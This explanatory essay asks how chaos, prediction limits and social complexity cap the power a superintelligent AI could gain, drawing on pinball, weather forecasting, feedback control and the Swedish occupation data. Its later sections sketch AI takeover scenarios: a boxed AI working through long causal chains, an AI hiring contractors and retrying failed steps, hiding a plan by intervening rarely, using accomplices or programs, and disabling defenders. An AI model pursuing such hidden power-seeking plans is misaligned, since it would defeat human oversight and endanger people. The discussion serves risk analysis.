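# How the complexity and predictability of the world limit what a capable AI can turn into power

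## What does it mean for an environment to limit a capable agent?

An AI system that reasons better than any person would have an advantage over people, but the size of that advantage depends on the system's goal and its environment. Better reasoning helps with some problems, while others stay about as hard as before because nobody can foresee the outcome or because finding the answer requires an experiment that takes years. Researchers who work on the long-term risks of AI disagree about how common these harder problems are. Their answers affect whether they expect a very capable AI to be one strong actor among many or one that nobody could resist.

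In a page of working notes titled *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares three games that limit a capable player to different degrees. Most people learn in childhood how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, and against such a player even the most capable machine imaginable can do no better than draw. People play chess well but far from perfectly, which leaves room for machines to do better, and the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. In pinball, no player can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, because small errors about the ball's position grow too fast. Heninger calculated in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) that these errors grow about fivefold per bounce.

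*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes two opposite reasons why a machine may have little advantage over people at a task: the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. The paper defines a superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. A proof that a superintelligence cannot do something is useful because it also applies to every less capable system.

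The pinball example concerns planning, though, and AI Impacts grants that a machine could still beat people at the game by reacting faster or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the table. A reader who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the discussion forum LessWrong pointed out that expert players already do this. Another, replying there to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, complained that an idealised ball with no player cannot show how well the game could be played. That seems right. The calculation puts a low limit on how well anyone can forecast the ball's path, but how much this limits a player depends on how much the player can steer the ball.

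### Capability, influence and the ceiling on a task

The word "intelligence" causes most of the confusion in this debate, because it sometimes means an ability to reason and sometimes means success at getting what one wants. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the first sense. It calls an agent more intelligent if it is better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and so on, and explicitly excludes "achieving objectives" from the definition. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use the second sense. Their measure scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses this measure as a rough guide to what superintelligence would be. If intelligence means success across environments, then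 a superintelligent agent succeeds by definition. But a high average doesn't guarantee the best result on each task, and even AIXI, the theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score on this measure, does not get the highest reward in every environment.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose splitting "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This distinction lets us ask how an environment can limit the power of a capable agent.

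*Capability* is how well an agent predicts, plans and solves problems, given fixed resources and access. If two programs have the same computer, the same files and one hour to find faults, the one that finds more is more capable. The definition fixes resources because a thousand copies of a program have more resources than one copy, but no copy is more capable than before. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog, Noahpinion, that the ability to build more machines could by itself raise productivity enormously, even if the machines' reasoning never got far past the human level.

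*Influence* is how far an agent can bring about its intended outcomes in the real world. An official of average ability who can close an airport has more influence over tomorrow's flights than a brilliant meteorologist whom nobody consults. Influence amounts to power when it is large and others cannot undo it. The agent's *environment* is everything it acts on and everything that affects it, including other people and rival agents.

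An agent's *action space* is the set of actions, and sequences of actions, it can take. The first player in noughts and crosses can choose from nine squares, but nobody could list everything a company might do next month.

The *skill ceiling* of a task is the best performance any agent could reach at it. The ceiling for guessing fair coin tosses is 50% accuracy. *Headroom* is the gap between human performance and that ceiling, so multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head has a lot of headroom and guessing coin tosses has none. AI Impacts also considers steepness, which is how much extra capability an agent needs to gain a given amount of skill. Two tasks may have the same headroom even though improving at one takes slightly more capability and improving at the other takes vastly more.

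Finally, a *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. A state that could disable every other country's armed forces at once would have one. Being the strongest state is not enough if the others could ally and defeat it.

### Why an outcome may be hard to predict

Chaos, which makes pinball hard to predict, is one of four reasons a forecast may fail. The distinction matters because different things would help in each case.

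In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Simulations of the atmosphere have kept improving at a range of a few days, but Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. Better instruments extend the forecast only a little. If an error multiplies tenfold every day, instruments ten times as precise add exactly one day of useful forecast.

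Chess involves no chance or hidden information. The result of perfect play follows from the rules, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. More computing power does help in chess, and so do shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues observe that theorems about intractable problems often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the theorems suggest.

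Missing information is a different kind of limit, because an agent has to get it by observation and no amount of calculation can supply it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, he writes, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

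A prediction can also fail because other agents react to it. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that a share will rise on Friday. Traders buy it on Thursday, so the price goes up then instead. AI Impacts suggests that markets are "anti-inductive" because people have an incentive to look for patterns and respond to them, and their responses tend to destroy the patterns. Keeping the forecast secret helps, at least until the forecaster's own trades reveal it. The difficulty of predicting a market also depends on how capable the other traders are, a factor that doesn't arise in predicting the weather.

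Real cases mix these. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, think that forecasts of elections and other geopolitical events contain a high "irreducible error" and that trained human forecasters already work near the limit. They may be right, but when forecasters stop improving, it looks much the same whatever the cause. Better polls would help if the problem is thin polling, but almost nothing would if it is chaos.

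### From computing power to influence

The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns can mean at least three things. Returns diminish when each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before, so the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the input and the output.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. How fast capability grows depends on how it scales with compute. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much compute as the last, capability rises slowly, by one step a year. If capability grows in proportion to compute, it rises tenfold a year. They do not claim to know which relationship holds, or whether the truth lies somewhere between. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also distinguishes limits on any reasoner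 from limits on the present method, since even the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same hardware.

The three games concern a different pair, capability and performance at a task. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the general claim that additional reasoning ability meets diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world domains. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that there are relatively few real tasks at which AI can leave people behind as it has in chess. Smith discusses their view together with a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an "optimality bound", so that improving it is like making an already round ball rounder. Chollet's conjecture is about how capable a reasoner can become, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view is about how much difference capability makes to the result, so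 either could be true even if the other is false.

The last pair is performance and influence. Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and lists other factors that may limit progress instead, such as data, the speed at which cells grow, or people's willingness to change their habits. Readers in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* pointed to a footnote in which he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly while factors other than intelligence eventually limit its effect. He is forecasting strong returns early in the chain and weak ones late in it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) puts the point about access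 more starkly, arguing that an agent with decisive authority can have a huge effect on the world while understanding very little, whereas even perfect intelligence and knowledge have a negligible effect if the agent can neither act nor communicate.

Chess shows that a limit at one link is a poor guide to the others. Returns are poor from computing power to capability, excellent from capability to winning, and close to nil from winning to influence. Suppose every position offers thirty legal moves. To look one move further ahead for each side, a brute-force program must examine 30 × 30 = 900 times as many positions, so a computer a thousand times faster can search barely one move deeper. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force alone fails at chess; the gains came from cleverer search, using heuristics and estimates of how good a position is. Someone who looked only at the arithmetic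 might have concluded that machines would never surpass the best humans. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects to this style of argument in general because it ignores extra resources and the nonlinear returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. In chess, moves that are each only slightly better add up over a game to a win. But a program that wins every game gains no influence over anything outside the game.

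### Why the question bears on catastrophic risk

Many accounts of an AI takeover infer superior power from superior intelligence, often without arguing for the inference. Heninger and Johnson find a tacit assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They connect it with the French mathematician Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. In an extreme version described by AI Impacts, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. The story fails because the chain would pass through chaotic steps that no planner could foresee. But AI Impacts also says that few people's worries depend on this story.

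Carlsmith's version is much harder to dismiss. His argument has six premises. The first is that by 2070 it will be feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering and persuasion. The others are that developers will have strong incentives to build these systems; that systems which don't seek power will be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones which do; that some will seek power in damaging ways; that this will scale until humanity is permanently powerless; and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In 2021 he put the probability that all six are true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%.

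This requires enough headroom in a handful of tasks that matter, and an advantage that survives whatever people do in response. The AI doesn't have to be good at pinball, and no single system has to hold a decisive strategic advantage, since Carlsmith counts the combined effect of many systems. He is also cautious about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. He points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

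*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's account of the dangers of AI, defines the AI it discusses first by intelligence, as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The full definition, taken from *Machines of Loving Grace*, also includes internet access, the ability to direct people and laboratory equipment, and millions of copies working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Much of the danger may therefore come from resources and access that somebody has given the AI.

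There are two broad views of how far the environment would limit a highly capable AI. On the first, the activities that confer power are mostly unpredictable, or depend on slow experiments and other people's cooperation, so the AI would remain one strong actor among several. On the second, the limits are real but uneven. The AI can avoid the unpredictable parts of the world and work where headroom is large, perhaps in domains with more options than its rivals can search, correcting its course as it goes. A modest lead there may grow into a decisive one. Amodei takes a position between these views. He rejects both an instant transformation and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, and he expects intelligence to get around many of the other constraints in time. AI Impacts thinks that chaos makes the gap between humans and a superintelligence smaller than one might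 expect, but it still doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete.

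## Does chaos cap what a capable agent can achieve?

Chaos provides the closest thing in this debate to a mathematical proof that intelligence can only achieve so much. If small errors grow exponentially, nobody can forecast far ahead, and extra intelligence helps very little. Few people who know the mathematics dispute this, but they disagree about whether it also means that nobody can reliably get what they want from a chaotic system.

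### How long a forecast lasts

Suppose a forecaster's first measurement of a chaotic system is slightly wrong, by an amount ε₀. After a time t the error has grown to about

ε(t) = ε₀e^(λt)

where e is the constant 2.718... and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearby starting points separate. If λ is 0.69 per day, errors double once a day.

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting ε(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

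T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Extra precision has sharply diminishing returns, because the length of the useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring ten times more precisely adds the same fixed time, 2.3/λ, to a crude forecast as to an excellent one. To double the horizon, the forecaster has to square the ratio Δ/ε₀, so someone whose starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable error must reduce it to a millionth. A more intelligent forecaster may reduce the error by building better instruments or finding a better theory, but neither changes λ, which is a property of the system.

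### The pinball calculation

Heninger simplifies pinball to three round discs arranged in a triangle near the top of a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce among the discs for as long as possible.

The error grows fivefold because the discs are curved. Suppose two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance d apart, hit a disc of radius R. They strike it at slightly different points, where the directions its surface faces differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2d/R, and after crossing the gap L to the next disc they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5.

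Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. The formula gives the same answer. With λ = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizons for different starting errors are as follows.

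| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

If a person can judge the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, a machine that measured it a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine bounces further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement in precision would add only about 4.3 bounces (ln 1,000 / ln 5).

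Heninger argues that nobody could make that further improvement, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that determining the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. This limit seems too strict for a pinball, which is heavy. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow starting errors as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives a horizon of about 22 bounces. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the discs would spoil the forecast much sooner. But the correction hardly matters to the argument, since a ten-million-fold change in the assumed precision less than doubles the horizon.

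### Lawrence's general argument

Pinball is an unusually simple case because the ball follows known rules of motion. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence made a broader version of the argument in *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a critical review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of superintelligent machines.

Lawrence starts from the premise that intelligent decisions depend on predictions. Simulating the world exactly is infeasible, because the simulation's complexity grows exponentially with how far ahead one looks, so any agent has to use simplified models. These differ from the world in ways the agent doesn't know, and the errors accumulate as it forecasts further ahead. Past some point the prediction is too uncertain to be useful, and more computing power no longer helps. Lawrence compares intelligence with precision in machining. Machine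 tools are used to make better machine tools, and they long ago surpassed the precision of the human hand, but nobody expects them to become infinitely precise.

This is a good argument that there is a ceiling, but it doesn't show where it is, as Lawrence acknowledges. He tends to agree with Bostrom that intelligence will level off far above the human level, although he doubts that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala quotes Lawrence's argument and replies that limits to prediction give no reason to think humans are close to them. He also points out that people don't calculate every possibility either. Experts learn which few cues matter, and a machine could learn better ones.

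Lawrence also argues that an agent that understands how little it can foresee will often suspend judgement and hold off from acting, so he finds it implausible that a superintelligence would pursue an extreme plan with total confidence. Waiting is sometimes right, but it has drawbacks, and Lawrence accepts that deadlines eventually force a decision. An uncertain agent could also gather information or build up reserves in case its plans go wrong, so its uncertainty offers little reassurance to people who worry about AI systems accumulating resources.

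Lawrence returned to the subject in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). Laplace's all-seeing intellect would need the laws of nature, complete data about the present, and enough computing power to work out the consequences. Lawrence asks whether a proof that no shortcut can replace one of these would amount to an impossibility theorem for such minds, and says he doesn't know. He notes that Laplace introduced the intellect as a contrast to human ignorance, which Laplace then gave as the reason people need probability. Such a theorem would rule out something close to perfect foresight, but few accounts of dangerous AI require that.

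### What the weather shows

The weather is a better test than pinball, because meteorologists have spent decades measuring how far ahead they can forecast it. They usually judge a forecast by how closely its departures from the normal climate, such as unusually high pressure over Spain and unusually low pressure over Poland, match the real ones. A correlation of 1 between the two would be perfect, and by convention a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network whose forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up stay above 0.6 for 9.1 days. They found that forecasts from Pangu-Weather, an AI model from the Chinese company Huawei, stay above it for 9.3 days.

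These AI models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. They beat the best physics-based models on many of the usual measures and need far less computing power to run. Earlier researchers had thought this kind of success nearly impossible. One estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a particular method, searching the records for a day almost identical to today and copying what happened next, but people took it as a limit on all forecasting from past data. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to another, and they can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

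AI has so far improved the cost and accuracy of weather forecasts more than their range. Useful forecasts of daily weather still reach only nine or ten days ahead, and AI models have trouble with extreme events unlike anything in their training data.

The usual estimate of how far ahead a perfect forecaster could predict the weather is about two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 study in which the errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz raised the possibility that forecasts have a fixed limit that no gain in precision can extend, because errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems. Suppose an error in a large system takes a week to ruin the forecast, an error in a feature half as big takes half a week to spread to the large system, and so on down the scale. The total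 is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... days, which never exceeds 14 however small the first error is. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. It is more restrictive than the horizon formula, because each tenfold gain in precision adds less time than the last instead of the same amount.

More recent simulations put the limit somewhat later. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews work suggesting that a tenfold reduction in today's errors in the starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, forecast errors level off after about 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many slightly different forecasts can preserve some skill for about 23 days.

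Vonich and Hakim then ran an experiment that challenges the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 different times in 2020. After each run they compared the forecast with the actual weather, worked out which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the model again. Repeating this many times reduced the error in every case and cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 runs, adjusted using 32 days of later weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

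Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim claim that there are starting conditions that lead to a good month-long forecast. The adjustments might merely cancel out GraphCast's own mistakes, so Vonich and Hakim also tried the adjusted starting conditions in Pangu-Weather. This reduced the four-day error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so part of the improvement carries over to a different model, but much of it probably doesn't. The adjustments may still have corrected real errors in the weather data, because they were about as large as ordinary errors in that data, and on average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which balloon measurements also suggest the data underestimate.

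Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from such models. AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect. A very small change to the starting conditions grows more slowly in them than in physics-based simulations. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast features. To test the idea, they trained 12 networks of the same design on records of an artificial weather system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the records were. The network trained on the complete record reproduced the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. The second network had in effect learned a smoother world, in which errors grew about eight times more slowly.

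Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, showed a similar pattern. With the one-hour version, small errors grew more realistically and the useful range dropped from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that drop may come from the model's own mistakes, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and its mistakes feed into each new run. The artificial system still illustrates the general point that a forecaster who cares only about large patterns can sometimes do better by ignoring the small ones than by trying to follow them.

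The two papers don't settle how far ahead the atmosphere can ultimately be predicted. Vonich and Hakim think small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly, in which case the atmosphere is predictable for at least a month. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models are accurate partly because they omit the processes that make errors grow. Either way, longer forecasts would need much more accurate starting data. In GraphCast, small errors eventually double about once a day. At that rate, extending a useful forecast from ten days to thirty requires starting data about a million times as accurate, because twenty doublings multiply an error by 2²⁰. Vonich and Hakim ran into a version of this problem when their adjustments for periods longer than two weeks had to be so fine that they switched to arithmetic with more digits.

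An agent can still often predict the odds beyond the prediction horizon. Heninger and Johnson note that for fairly simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion can be predicted long after the particular path cannot. An insurer, for example, can set a sensible premium for flood cover without knowing which houses will flood. Statistical prediction fails when the statistics change unpredictably, or when the system can settle into several different patterns of behaviour depending on how it started. A more capable agent might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the details lost to chaos.

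### Steering instead of forecasting

The best-known reply is a line often credited to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." The wording may not be his. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote it to describe the idea behind a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950 about using large computers in meteorology. The idea is that if a tiny disturbance can cause a storm, a tiny disturbance in the right place might prevent one.

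The essayist Gwern applied this in a scathing criticism of the pinball essay. Heninger had written that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently well. Gwern answered that professional players can keep a ball going for days and stop mainly because they get tired. He complained that the prediction horizon of twelve bounces was irrelevant to the argument, because the essay would have reached the same conclusion about skill with a horizon of 120 or 1,200. He added that someone who badly wanted a high score would not have to play fairly, and could use magnets, reprogram the machine or pay a professional to play.

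Heninger had himself described how professionals do it. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it safely. He thinks this shows that chaos restricts players, because they have to organise the whole game around avoiding the chaotic discs. Gwern thinks it shows that the restriction barely lowers their scores. Gwern has the stronger argument about how many points a skilled player can score, but it relies on the table having flippers and ramps in useful places. If the score depended only on bounces among the three discs, and the player could not touch the ball after launching it, Heninger's twelve-bounce limit on prediction would leave very little room for skill.

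Other critics say that if chaos made planning hopeless, human achievements would be impossible too, because people also have to plan among chaotic systems. A defender could answer that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding and that the rest is mostly noise. The mathematics of chaos doesn't support this claim about how much is left to discover. If the claim were true, it would be a real limit on AI, but it would also imply that human progress is nearly over.

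The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled the relation between prediction and adjustment in *Prediction: The Long and Short of It* (2021). They point out that someone who can change course can use a series of short forecasts, although people who complain about poor long-range forecasts often assume that good decisions need them. In their model, predicting the near future can be worth much more than predicting the distant future, even when changing course is expensive. How far this applies depends on the decision. A farmer who sows wheat can choose again next year, but one who plants an orchard has committed the land for decades and has more reason to care about the distant climate.

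### A system that nobody can forecast and anyone can control

A simple equation shows how forecasting can fail while control succeeds. Let x(t) be how far something has strayed from its intended position at step t, in millimetres, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 5x(t) + u(t) + noise

Each step multiplies the deviation by five, as each bounce does in pinball. The controller chooses the correction u(t). The noise is an unpredictable disturbance of up to 1 mm in either direction.

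Suppose an agent has to plan every correction in advance. It knows the equation perfectly and starts with x at exactly zero. After one step, it may be wrong about x by 1 mm. Each further step multiplies the error by 5 and can add another 1 mm, so the error can grow to 6, 31, 156 and then 781 mm by the fifth step. Greater intelligence would not help, because the agent's model is already perfect.

If the controller measures x at each step and sets u = −5x, the correction cancels the growth and leaves only the latest disturbance, so x stays within 1 mm of zero as long as the controller keeps working. If it stopped, its forecast of x ten steps ahead would be as useless as anyone else's, but it can keep x near zero because it never needs that forecast.

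Engineers call this *feedback control*: the controller repeatedly observes the system and corrects it, without forecasting its whole path. The measurements don't have to be very precise either. Suppose an observer watches x and can send the controller one message per step from a fixed list. At the start of a step, the controller knows only that x lies in some range of width W. With six possible messages, the observer can tell the controller which sixth of the range x is in. The equation then stretches that sixth to a width of 5W/6, and the noise adds 2 mm. If W is 12 mm, the new width is 10 + 2 = 12 mm, so x stays within 6 mm of its target indefinitely. With only five messages, the new width is W + 2 mm, so the range keeps growing without limit.

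So the observer needs more than five possible messages, or more than log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits of information per step. A fixed list of six messages carries about 2.6 bits. The general result is called the data-rate theorem. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved an exact version for systems of this form. If each step multiplies the deviation by a, the controller needs one more message than the whole-number part of a, so it needs six when a is 5. Their proof allows for occasional very large disturbances, and the result extends to cases where a small fraction of the messages is lost. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a controller with limited information can also stabilise an even less predictable system, in which the growth factor varies at random, if it changes its strategy over time.

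The same quantity explains why the pinball forecast eventually fails. The forecaster loses 2.3 bits of information about the ball's position at every bounce. Knowing the position to the width of an atom, on a scale of 2 cm, amounts to about 28 bits, which is enough for twelve bounces. A player who has to plan the whole path needs all 28 bits before the launch, but one who could see and nudge the ball at every bounce would need only 2.3 bits each time, which an ordinary camera could provide.

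### What feedback needs

Feedback depends on conditions that intelligence alone does not provide, including timely observation. If the controller in the example learns the value of x one step late, x can stray by 6 mm instead of 1. With a delay of two steps it can stray by 31 mm, and with three steps by 156 mm. These numbers match those in the failed forecast because the controller has to forecast across its own delay. An agent that receives observations quickly only has to forecast moments ahead. If it had to wait a month for weather observations, even the forecast horizon in Vonich and Hakim's most favourable result would barely be long enough.

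The agent also needs *actuators*, the means of acting on the system, that are strong enough. Suppose the largest correction available is 20 mm. That is ample while x stays within 1 mm, because the controller never needs more than 5 mm. But 20 mm is too little once x reaches 6 mm. The next step carries x to 30 mm, and the full correction brings it back only to 10 mm. Even with the full correction applied every time, x is at 30 mm one step later and 130 mm the step after that.

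The agent also has to keep acting. If it misses two corrections in a row, x can be 31 mm out before the next one takes effect, which is too far for the 20 mm actuator to correct.

The weather meets the first condition fairly well, thanks to satellites and weather stations, but not the second, because no existing machine can push a hurricane. AI Impacts describes the weather as partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but only if the controller adjusts its actions daily. An agent can often work on something more manageable than the chaotic system itself. Gwern suggests, for example, that someone who cares about hurricane damage can change tax and insurance rules so that fewer people build houses on the coast. For that purpose, the path of a particular storm hardly matters.

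Gwern also observes that speed, good prediction and strong actuators can partly replace one another. His example is the tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The plasma is highly chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but control systems that are very fast and not very sophisticated can hold it in place.

In the worked example, the rule u = −5x already gives the best possible result, since no controller can cancel noise it cannot foresee. A superintelligence could do no better than a cheap circuit that applies this rule. Its capability would matter earlier, in discovering that the growth factor is five or in deciding where to put the sensors and which system to control. With feedback, chaos need not stop a capable agent from reaching its goals, but an AI is unlikely to gain a large advantage over people in chaotic systems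 they already control well.

### Hidden chains and corrected plans

These conditions explain what is wrong with the AI Impacts story in which a confined AI ends humanity by changing one listener's tone of voice. After it has spoken, the AI observes nothing and corrects nothing, like the agent that had to plan everything in advance. If each link in the chain multiplies errors by five, the first nudge must be accurate to about one part in 244 million for a chain of 12 links, and about one part in 60 million billion for a chain of 24. Nobody can control another person's tone of voice that finely, and the noise added at later links would spoil the plan anyway.

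An AI with internet access and money could instead pursue the same goal by hiring a contractor, checking the work and finding someone else if the contractor failed. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. Without checking, the whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time. If the agent can notice each failure and try once more, the chance rises to about 82%, and with a second retry to about 98%. The improvement comes from having more chances to observe and act, not from better prediction, and those chances depend on the access that people give the agent.

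Correcting a plan repeatedly makes it easier to notice, because the agent has to receive reports and send instructions, and other people may see either. If the agent intervenes less often to stay hidden, it loses some control, at least where errors grow quickly.

Chaos does not rule out every long and secret plan, though. Some links in a plan correct their own errors. A letter with a small mistake in the address usually still arrives because postal workers fix it, and the sender doesn't have to watch. An agent can also leave behind an accomplice who shares its aim, or a program that pursues it, to correct errors. The plan then has feedback at every link even if the agent has lost contact. How reliably an agent could recruit and direct accomplices depends on how predictable people are, which the mathematics of chaos does not establish.

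Anyone trying to stop the plan can also use feedback. A defender who watches the same system more closely than the agent and corrects it sooner can cancel the agent's pushes with fairly simple rules, without understanding the agent's goal. This doesn't work if the agent disables the defender first.

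## Do people and politics reward extra intelligence?

Nobody has equations that describe how a parliament or a boardroom behaves, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for one as Heninger did for pinball. Claims about how much intelligence helps in social life therefore have to rest on evidence of how well people forecast, lead and persuade, and more recently of how well machines forecast.

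### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that an AI's advantage over people will be large in engineering but small in long-range strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that this would put an AI in charge of society.

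Their argument begins by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal yields something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or software that passes or fails its tests. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until somebody has carried it out. Taking over the world is a long-term goal because it would take years of planning and involve many people.

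Barak and Edelman also argue that the error in a forecast grows with the time horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as "next year will be an average year". A sophisticated forecaster beats the simple rule by a wide margin over short horizons, but the margin shrinks to nothing as the horizon lengthens. They expect companies and countries to behave this way because they consist of many people who are hard to predict and who affect one another. They claim that small differences at the start matter a great deal later in these systems, but not that the systems meet the strict mathematical definition of chaos.

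Extra ability should therefore help most with problems that are moderately predictable. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions that a rule of thumb can answer and "cloud-like" questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between. Engineering problems fall in this middle range, so an AI engineer may far outclass a human one. Most of a chief executive's work is less predictable, so an AI in that job would have little advantage over a human with AI engineers and advisers.

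A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. The only full justification for the move may be an enormous tree of possibilities. An AI executive would lack such a complete tree, because in business it would be full of branches that nobody had thought of. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a sensible board would follow the AI's plan blindly, given how much people disagree about whether even human chief executives are any good.

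The point about forecasts is sound, but a strategist rarely needs to know exactly what will happen. Cash, allies and a good reputation are useful in most futures, and a company can build them up without knowing which recession or which rival is coming. It can also pursue a long-term goal in short steps, using feedback to correct each one. Barak and Edelman's curve describes how quickly forecasts get worse, not how much an intelligent agent gains by being better at acquiring such assets.

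### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from Dal Bó and colleagues, who sorted Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests by occupation. The average score is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
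| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

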